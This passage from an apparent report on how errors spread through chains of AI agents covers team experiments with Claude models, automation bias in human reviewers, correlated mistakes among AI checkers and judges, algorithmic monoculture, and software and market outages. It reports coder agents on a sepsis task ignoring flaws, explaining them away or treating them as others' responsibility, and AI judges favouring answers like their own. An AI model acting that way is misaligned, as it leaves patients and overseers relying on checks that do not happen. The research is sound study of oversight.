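An agent may also notice a problem and leave it alone. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues gave the same programming job to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders. All the agents in a run used the same version of Anthropic's Claude. The job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but it was impossible to meet both targets.

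The teams' software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' software did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On the second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A model's general ability therefore did not predict how well a team of its copies would behave.

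Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. In the runs with Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents, even though each team had nine members who could have done so. Agents in teams were more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or treat it as someone else's responsibility. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have long studied it in bystanders at emergencies.

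In a statistical analysis across the five models, those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. On the recommender, they consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation.

The teams were choosing between two targets, so this is only indirect evidence about inherited errors. But the same behaviour would help an inherited error spread. A coder responsible for one module has little reason to test what the other seven produce, and developers usually want assignments followed closely.

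Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having coders review each other's work, giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, and telling reviewers to concentrate on safety. They also told every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system's safety. None of this closed the gap on the sepsis task. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models.

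Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable approach added a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This brought teams to about the level of single agents on both tasks, except with Opus 4.6 on the recommender, where an 8-point gap remained. The document alone helped modestly but did not make agents test more, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders' individual decisions more cautious. A similar combination also worked best for teams of agents writing consulting proposals. All these results come from Claude models, and other companies' models may respond differently.

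### The person at the end of the chain

A chain may end with a person who approves the result, but people are prone to automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. According to the report, the strength of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

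Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The table from the report was on the same screen, so participants had the evidence that the reviewer in the Boeing example lacked. They caught 82% of spelling-type errors, such as confusing two digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

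No group worked without suggestions, so some of these misses may have been ordinary misreadings. But participants with a favourable view of AI overlooked more errors than sceptical ones. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the rest, but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse.

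Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of telling teachers that a grade came from an AI. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10, and said that either a colleague or an AI had given it. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out. When the work deserved 8, the teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.39 points if they were told a colleague had graded it and 1.59 if they were told an AI had, an increase of 22% after statistical adjustment. When the work deserved only 2, the supposed source made no significant difference. Most of the error occurred whichever source was named, which suggests that teachers tended to stay close to any grade they were shown.

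Expertise helps, but experts still follow bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

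Other results are milder. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before they saw an AI's advice. Members of the general public then switched to a wrong answer on that advice at a rate of 9.0%, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, at a rate of 3.9%. Committing to an answer first may have protected them, although these rates are not directly comparable with the radiologists' scores. In a clinical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, physicians who had a chatbot's help wrote notes statistically indistinguishable from those of physicians without it. The physicians with the chatbot were evidently not copying its assessments wholesale, but the comparison of notes does not measure how many wrong assessments they would have caught.

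The emissions checkers, teachers and radiologists all had the evidence in front of them. But someone who approves the Boeing report without opening the filing sees only a fluent account of rising costs, in which the original mistake may no longer be visible.

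## Does using several different models protect a chain?

Whoever approves the Boeing report might feel safer if a second AI model had checked it first. Models from different companies may have different weaknesses, so each could catch errors the other misses. The second check helps less the more often both models miss the same errors.

### Two checkers that miss the same things

Suppose two checkers each miss a share q of the errors they see, and an error gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are unrelated, the share that gets through is q × q. Otherwise it also depends on the correlation between their misses, r, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checkers always miss the same errors:

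share missed by both = q² + r × q(1 − q)

The table shows the result for two checkers that each miss 20% of errors.

| Correlation (r) | Errors missed by both | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the pair lets through more than three times as many errors as two independent checkers would. It also lets through more than a single checker that misses 10% of errors, so replacing the first checker with a better one can help more than adding a second.

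The formula counts only misses. If either checker can stop an output, the pair will usually raise more false alarms than one checker alone.

### How often models fail together

The largest set of measurements comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

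Models from the same company or built on the same architecture agreed more in their mistakes. Pairs of accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between the two models. Comparing their answers would have exposed almost none of those errors.

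These percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They are not values of r, which depends on how often both are wrong. The difference matters if an operator investigates whenever two models disagree. At 60% agreement, this check would still expose 40% of the cases in which both were wrong.

A model that judges another's answer from its own knowledge gives no protection against a mistake the two share, because it would accept the wrong answer as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge 39 others' answers to hard questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' actual accuracy. For example, the larger of two Qwen models rated the smaller one 71% correct and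 a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against 41%. This shows only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less like its judge without also changing how good it is.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Those models are now old, but newer studies of AI judges suggest the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked leading models from different companies to choose the better of two answers, and found an average correlation of 0.42 between their errors. The correlation among Google's own Gemini models was 0.40, so using models from different companies did not make the errors more independent. At a correlation of 0.42, two checkers that each miss 20% of errors would both miss the same 10.7%.

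Adding more judges of the same kind soon adds little. If every pair of judges has the same correlation r, a standard formula from survey statistics shows that n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.42, six judges are equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and even a thousand are equivalent to no more than 2.4. The measured value for six leading models was 1.88. Adding five weaker, openly available models raised it to 3.83, because the two groups had fewer errors in common. But weaker judges also make more mistakes, and the most varied panel did not always vote most accurately. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models provided about 2.2 independent votes and reports that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member.

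The highest correlations come from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. Each forecast's error was the stated probability minus the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Between pairs of models, the errors had correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Excluding the events whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the average correlation.

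This measure overstates how alike the models are. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would miss each outcome by the same amount in the same direction. The figures therefore should not be used as r in the formula above. Spiro compares them with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research on other questions.

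Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. After ChatGPT's release, the site's forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted, but only as much as would be expected if both were moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured.

### When a second model helps

A different model has one clear advantage over the model that made the mistake, which is that it is less likely to accept the wrong answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) showed models wrong answers to questions about medical images, without revealing which model had written each one. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's, even after adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

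The benefit of having a different model review the work depends on which model the operator picks. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the best outside reviewer found 58% of factual errors, compared with 48% for the original model, and 53% of inconsistencies, compared with 37%. But the six outside reviewers tested found between 35% and 58% of factual errors, so some did worse than the original model. On code, the best outside reviewer found slightly more errors than the original model (40.0% against 36.7%) but raised more false alarms, and only 35.6% of its objections were correct, compared with 46.9% for the original model.

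Capability probably explains much of that range. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check difficult mathematics, found that Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in the work of two stronger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A weaker checker misses a stronger model's errors because it cannot follow the work, while an equally strong checker tends to make the same mistakes.

### Similar models or hard questions?

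Two models with nothing in common can still fail together because some errors are hard to catch. Suppose half of all errors are easy and no checker misses them, while each checker independently misses 40% of the hard half. Each checker then misses 20% of all errors. But 16% of the hard errors get past both checkers, which is 8% of the total and twice the 4% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates. The correlation between their misses is 0.25, even though neither checker's misses affect the other's.

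Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make this objection to the measurements by Kim and Goel and their colleagues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Garg also co-wrote Kim's paper, which gives the objection some credibility. The three researchers reanalysed the same kind of leaderboard data with a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Once the baseline accounted for difficulty, most of the excess agreement between models shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

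That result is inconclusive because the method has to infer difficulty from the models' own failures. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have much in common, and found almost no excess correlation. The excess correlation appeared when they added other companies' models, because those models could answer some of the questions that had looked hard. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

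Jo and colleagues reach different conclusions for the two leaderboards. For the one with mostly commercial models, they cannot tell whether the models share blind spots or merely find the same questions hard. In the other, which has many more developers, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers more closely than the subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of real similarity. Goel and colleagues had checked difficulty in a different way, and found that models' mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions. But they were testing whether difficulty explains why better models are more alike, not how much of the overall agreement it accounts for.

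The 8% of errors that both checkers miss get through whatever the reason, but the reason affects how much a third checker would help. In the example with hard and easy errors, a third checker would reduce the share missed from 8% to 3.2%. If the two checkers failed together because of a flaw in their common training data, a third model trained on that data might catch nothing more. The baseline in Jo and colleagues' argument therefore matters for predicting the value of another checker, and much less for measuring how well the present ones do.

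### When everyone chooses the most accurate model

The operator of a single chain can choose different checkers, but across a whole economy each company chooses for itself, and many may settle on the same system because it is the best. Economists and computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting one crop everywhere. The usual worry is that companies sharing a system will all fail at once when conditions change. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

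Their model has two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still free.

Two firms can each switch to a more accurate hiring tool and both end up slightly worse off. In a small example, three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own evaluator ranks them correctly half of the time and at random otherwise, while the shared algorithm ranks them correctly 53% of the time and at random otherwise. If both firms use their own evaluators, the average hire is worth 63.5. If one firm switches to the algorithm, its average rises to 64.7 and its rival's drops to 63.1. The rival then does better by switching too, which brings both to 63.3, below the 63.5 they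 started with.

The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. If the firms share a ranking, the second firm has to take the second name on a list that may be wrong. If it uses a separate ranking, its top choice may be a good candidate the other firm overlooked. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the rankings meet two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm that produces this trap.

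They do not show that the trap is common or severe. In the example, the loss is less than half a percent, and it disappears once the algorithm is right more than about 54% of the time. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, give an upper limit on the damage for any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the earlier paper is by Jon.) When no firm can gain by switching its source of advice, the combined value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible choice of sources would have achieved. This limit assumes that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If a shared algorithm is systematically biased, the limit weakens, and if the bias is severe enough, there is no limit.

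Kim and colleagues tested the idea with real CVs and job descriptions. In their simulated market, firms were worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen language model, and most successful when each used a recent model from one of five companies. Those recent models had more errors in common than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

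Applicants face a different risk, which is that every firm rejects the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed a quarter of the applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview from any firm. When the firms used a variety of language models, around 20% had none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable for the job, so not all of the rejections were mistakes.

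The hiring result depends on firms competing for the same candidates, and agents in a chain seldom compete this way. But the same incentive applies to chains. Each company that adopts the most accurate model benefits from its accuracy, while others bear part of the harm from correlated failures.

Insurers would bear some of that cost. If a thousand policyholders each have a 1% chance of a loss in a given year, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and the number will seldom be far from ten if the losses are independent. If all thousand depend on one model, the average is the same, but most years may bring no claims and one year may bring a thousand. Insurers seem wary of AI risks. Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that they were preparing to exclude such risks from policies. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock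 market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. These reports don't show that simultaneous claims are the main concern, since an insurer might also exclude a risk because it has too little history to set a price, and a single accident could be too large to cover.

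### Different models, same evidence

Two unrelated models will still make the same mistake if both read the same wrong document. *From Local Errors to System Failures* measured the effect of a shared source by planting factual errors in the material for questions that require facts from several documents. The error went either into the input that all the agents shared or to only one agent. Averaged over six ways of organising a team, the shared error cut accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the language model. An error given to one agent cut it by about 2 to 4 points.

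The largest of the three models answered the most questions correctly when nobody had tampered with the input, but the shared error still cut its teams' accuracy by 21 to 33 points. The size of the drop also depended on how the team was organised. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a team whose agents were all connected to each other, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that sent work back for correction.

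Part of the gap between the two conditions is simply a matter of dose, since more agents saw the error. But when only one agent had the false version, its colleagues still had the true one and could outvote or correct it. With a shared error, no agent had anything to contradict it. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and all three models came from the Qwen family, so the experiment does not show whether a mixed team would have resisted better. A stronger or different model might have recognised some false facts from memory. It would have had no such help with a company's unpublished sales forecast. (The paper also uses its measurements to choose which agent to correct.)

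The same distinction applies to the data that models learn from. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a developer with only one dataset can train several models that rarely all fail on the same case. Sometimes this is possible, because training involves random choices and a second run may get right what the first got wrong. But if the data lack the relevant examples, more runs won't help.

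Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a group that needs different treatment, and a dataset describes a thousand people drawn at random. There is a 37% chance that the dataset includes nobody from the group. If so, every model trained on it may fail that group. Tripling the data reduces the chance to 5%. Cohen and colleagues prove that failures of this type cannot in general be avoided without extra independent data.

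### What makes a check independent

A check is most likely to catch what a model missed if it uses evidence the model did not have or works in a different way. Singh and Pawar ran two detectors, GPT-4o and a number-matching program, on altered company figures, and comparing the two gives a rough test of this.

On the researcher agent's raw figures, GPT-4o missed 28% of the errors and the program missed 8%. 2.3% of the errors got past both, as expected if their misses were unrelated. By the final report, 24% got past both, compared with the 16% expected from unrelated misses, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. The checks hadn't changed, but some figures had dropped out of the text by then, which probably explains the correlation because both detectors would miss them.

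Checking the forecast of 105,000 units against data that did not come from the bar chart, such as the order book, would have exposed the error. But two databases that copy the same feed count as one source, and an operator can only discover this by tracing where their data came from.

A deterministic test, which follows fixed rules and always gives the same result, isn't prone to the same mistakes as a language model. Before anyone registered huggingface-cli, a registry lookup would have caught the mistake no matter how many models made it. But such a test catches only the kind of error it checks for. A program that recalculated the growth in Boeing's costs would have confirmed the analyst agent's 8.3%, because the agent had calculated it correctly from a wrong figure.

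A checker with access to the original filing can catch more kinds of error, because it can compare any claim in the report with the filing. But it may not understand what it reads. The people in Beck and colleagues' experiment had the company's table in front of them but still missed more than two thirds of the errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules to detect.

An operator can measure the correlation between two checks instead of guessing it from which companies made them. Kim and colleagues recommend something similar for AI judges: calibrating each pairing of judge and model against known answers. For two checks on a chain, the operator could plant, say, 200 known errors and record which ones each check misses. If each misses 40 and about 8 of those are the same errors, their misses are close to independent. If 27 are the same, the correlation is about 0.6, and the second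 check catches only about a third of the errors the first lets through.

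## What stopped earlier cascades in software and markets?

Errors cascaded through conventional software and automated markets long before anyone connected language models to each other. Engineers or regulators often published detailed accounts of the worst cascades. These accounts describe how people stopped an error after it had spread, which experiments on AI teams mostly leave out.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

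CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. Its core program, the sensor, runs deep inside Windows and loads early each time the machine starts. The company sends the sensor small content files that describe new attack techniques. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February of that year, when the company introduced a new type of attack description with 21 fields. The sensor's code supplied values for only 20. This did no harm for months because every description of that type had a wildcard in the last field, meaning "match anything", so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the descriptions released on 19 July required a real comparison in that field. The sensor tried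 to read a 21st value and went past the end of the list in memory, which crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike tested each file of this kind before release with a program called the Content Validator, but the program worked from a definition that listed 21 fields, and the file matched that definition. Because the file and the validator were both based on the same wrong number of fields, the validator could not detect the error. Running the file on a real sensor would have immediately exposed the mismatch between the definition and the sensor. CrowdStrike had run a sample on a sensor when it introduced the new file type, but did not repeat the test for each later file.

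Four earlier releases of the same type had caused no trouble, and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) cites this as one reason the company went ahead with the July release. But none of the four had used the 21st field, so their success was not evidence that the field worked.

The file also went to all customers at once. The usual protection is a staged rollout, which releases a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if nothing breaks. CrowdStrike did this with new versions of the sensor itself, which went to its own staff first, then early adopters, then everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. That choice did not cover content files, so even customers who used older sensor versions received the July file along with everyone else.

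CrowdStrike treated content files differently because they describe new attacks, and customers are exposed until the files arrive. But a crash shows up within minutes, so even a short first stage would have helped. If CrowdStrike had started with one machine in a thousand and stopped when those crashed, about 8,500 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. This rollback, a return to the last known good state, protected every machine that came online later. It did much less for machines that had already crashed, because many of them crashed again while starting up, before they could download the corrected file. Technicians had to delete the bad file from these machines by hand. By CrowdStrike's count, the number of Windows sensors online did not return to about 99% of its pre-update level until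 29 July, ten days after the release.

The company now releases content files in stages, with a waiting period at each stage, and lets customers decide when to receive them. It also changed the sensor to check the number of values before reading them, which protects a machine even if every earlier check fails.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a "feature file" that lists the traits it considers. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network.

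On 18 November 2025 at 11:05 UTC, engineers changed some permissions in the database. The query asked for the columns of a table without specifying which database it meant, and under the new permissions it returned extra copies. The resulting file exceeded a limit of 200 features in the software that loads it. (Cloudflare (2025) writes that the file doubled in size and also that it normally held about 60 features, which would make only about 120, so one of the figures must be loose.)

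The size check detected that the file was too big, but nobody had written code to handle that result, for example by keeping the previous file. As a result, the program that routes traffic crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of that program at the time, and only the new version crashed on the bad file. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers' rules for blocking bots acted on these false scores and turned away large numbers of real visitors.

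An automated test detected a problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers. Engineers were not confident of the cause until 13:37. They suspected an attack at first, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, so each rebuild produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database ran the query. The company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence, and this made an attack look more likely.

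The database change was rolled out in stages, but that did not help. The file went to the whole network every five minutes, so a fault in one part of the database could reach every machine. The staging only made the symptoms harder to interpret.

At 14:24 the engineers stopped the system from producing new files, then rolled back to an old one. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. They had to stop new files as well because the next rebuild could otherwise have replaced the good file within five minutes. Restarting other services and clearing a backlog of logins took until 17:06. Of the three hours between the first errors and the main repair, the engineers spent more than two finding the cause.

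Cloudflare announced that it would check its own configuration files as strictly as input from users, and add more switches for turning a feature off everywhere. Such switches carry their own risk. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December. Engineers were urgently protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React's server software when they turned off an internal testing tool through a system that updates the whole network within seconds. This exposed an old bug. For about 25 minutes, it disrupted more than a quarter of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

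### United Airlines, September 2008

The next case began with a true news story that was missing its date, and no system crashed. The *Chicago Tribune* had reported United Airlines' bankruptcy in December 2002. The airline recovered, but the article stayed in the online archive of a sister newspaper, the *South Florida Sun-Sentinel*. Early on Sunday, 7 September 2008, a link to it appeared in that site's automatic list of popular business stories. The papers' owner said a single visit at a quiet hour was enough to put it there.

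Google's news crawler, a program that searches websites for new articles, found the link soon afterwards. According to Google, the page showed the current date at the top but not the story's original date. Google News listed the story as new.

On Monday, someone at an investment research firm found the story through a Google search and posted a summary on Bloomberg's service for traders. Shares in United's parent company fell from about $12 to $3 within minutes, and Nasdaq halted trading in them. The company denied the story, and trading resumed a little over an hour later. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011) found that the shares still closed 11% down that day and took about a week to return to the price its model predicted.

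The popularity list and the crawler both worked as intended. The list ranked stories by visits, regardless of age, and the crawler was built to classify prominently placed links as news. The researcher could have checked the story against another source, but saw a plausible article about a struggling airline in a bad year for airlines. Commentators suspected that trading programs reacted to the headline without human input, but nobody has established how much of the selling came from programs.

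Nasdaq stopped the fall by halting trading, but only someone who knew the facts could show that the story was false. In this case United could deny it at once, and the halt gave the denial time to reach traders before they sold any more shares at $3.

### The flash crash of May 2010

The US stock market also had automatic halts in those years, but only for very large falls in the whole market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, many share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The US securities and futures regulators published a joint report on this "flash crash" that September.

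According to the SEC and CFTC's joint report on the flash crash of May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time. The contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tracked the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. Most of the early buyers were fast trading firms, whose own programs soon started passing the contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the trading volume, so the fund company's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

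The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system detected that the next trades would push the price too far and automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

The market-wide trading halt did not take effect because, after 2:30 p.m., it required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the index fell by about 9%.

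Many individual shares kept falling after the five-second pause. Trading firms had set their own programs to pause when prices moved strangely, in case the data were wrong. This was sensible for each firm, but so many paused at once that hardly any buyers were left. Some sell orders were then filled against one-cent placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices were back to sensible levels by 3:00 p.m.

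Pauses helped in the futures market because the exchange held back buyers and sellers alike, so both could return together. They did harm in the stock market, where firms paused individually while others kept trading.

The original fault is less certain here than in the software cases. US authorities later prosecuted Navinder Sarao, a British trader who had tried to mislead other traders that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but researchers still disagree about how much his orders or the fund company's program contributed to the crash.

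### Do automatic pauses work?

The recovery after that five-second pause is the best-known evidence for automatic pauses, but it is a single case with nothing to compare it to. The regulators found that selling pressure eased and buying interest rose during the pause. But a price that has dropped 5% in a few minutes without any news might have recovered without a pause.

The exchanges added automatic halts for single shares in 2010, and later lowered the threshold for the first market-wide halt to a 7% fall in the S&P 500. Falling prices triggered this 15-minute halt four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. However, the exchanges that ran the halts took part in that review, which also had no comparable market without halts to compare against.

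Critics argue that an expected trading pause can cause the fall it is meant to prevent. If traders know that trading will stop after a 7% fall, anyone who wants to sell has a reason to do so at 6%. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows with a mathematical model that a trading halt can make prices more volatile as they approach the threshold, and so make the halt itself more likely. China's experience in January 2016 seems to support this. Its new rule paused trading for 15 minutes when a share index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January the index fell by 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening, and reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, on its fourth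 day of use. Prices were already under pressure that week, so the rule was not the only cause, but with the thresholds so close together, anyone who had not yet sold had very little time to do so before the market closed.

Taken together, this evidence supports short pauses with thresholds well away from ordinary price movements, but not strongly.

Pre-trade limits act earlier than trading pauses, which start only after prices have moved. The limits check each order before it reaches the exchange and reject it if it is too large, too far from the current price or more than the customer can pay for. In November 2010, the US securities regulator required brokers to have such limits.

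On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A technician had installed new code on only seven of its eight servers, and old, unused code on the eighth started sending orders by mistake. Most of the orders were small, so a cap on single orders would not have helped much. Knight needed a limit on their total, and the regulator found that it had no adequate one.

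Knight also tried a rollback, which made things worse. Its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which activated the old code there too. Restoring an earlier version is safe only if that version still works with the surrounding systems as they are now.

### The outages of November 2026

In one week of November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's email, US air traffic control, several banks, Apple's payment service and a National Security Agency network. Many people suspected a common cause, and some suspected AI. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin blamed AI in a television interview, citing a theory from a contact he would not name. In the same interview, he called the incidents unrelated.

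A more specific theory is that the outages come from rushed patches, which are software updates that fix security flaws. AI models now find such flaws very quickly, and companies hurry to fix them before attackers with similar tools can exploit them. The evidence for this theory is much stronger for some outages than for others.

| Outage | Explanation from the operator or officials | Evidence for a hurried patch |
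|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | A dormant Windows defect, exposed by heavy load | None in Microsoft's explanation |
| Air traffic control, 13 November | A badly installed router (preliminary finding) | None; the work was a network upgrade |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug; an FBI official pointed to a release that day | Unnamed sources and a senator's office |
| NSA, same week | No public technical account seems to exist | Unnamed sources and a senator's office |

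Microsoft's outage lasted nearly 24 hours, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that it affected 74 countries. Microsoft (2026) traced it to a defect in the servers that connect users to their mailboxes. On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to those that remained, and North American use was at its peak. The defect then made servers stop responding under the load. The service automatically redistributed traffic, which would normally help, but here it probably put more strain on the servers that were still working.

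Investigators know most about the air traffic failure. Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recorded about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds on its network, which destabilised old equipment at 17 of its 22 main control centres. Flights stopped from about 3:30 until 8:15 p.m., and the network settled once L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked two sites, one in Texas and one in Arkansas. Blocking them worked quickly, but CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage* (2026) reports that the contractor took several hours to locate the source.

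The parties still disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris announced on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible, and that a recent switch from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. The router's maker had said earlier that its device worked as the installer had configured it. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that the FAA's head told Congress on 1 December that the preliminary root cause was a "bad installation". In the FAA's account, a fault in the main fibre line kept the new router from configuring itself. None of the three explanations involves AI or a security patch.

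Chase blamed the outages on a software bug in its own hardware systems. According to *Chase blames a software bug for Monday’s US online banking outages* (Dina, 2026), the bank said others were affected only where they had a transaction with Chase. The failure therefore seems to have spread only one step, as delayed payments. Lichtenberg mentions an FBI official's remark about a software release, which fits the patch theory, but companies release software for many reasons.

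The direct evidence for the theory comes from people with access to private briefings. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a report by *The Washington Sun*, in which three unnamed sources said bank executives and the NSA had given members of Congress this explanation. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). These sources were in a position to know and may well be right, but neither Chase nor the NSA has publicly confirmed the theory, and both accounts may come from the same briefings.

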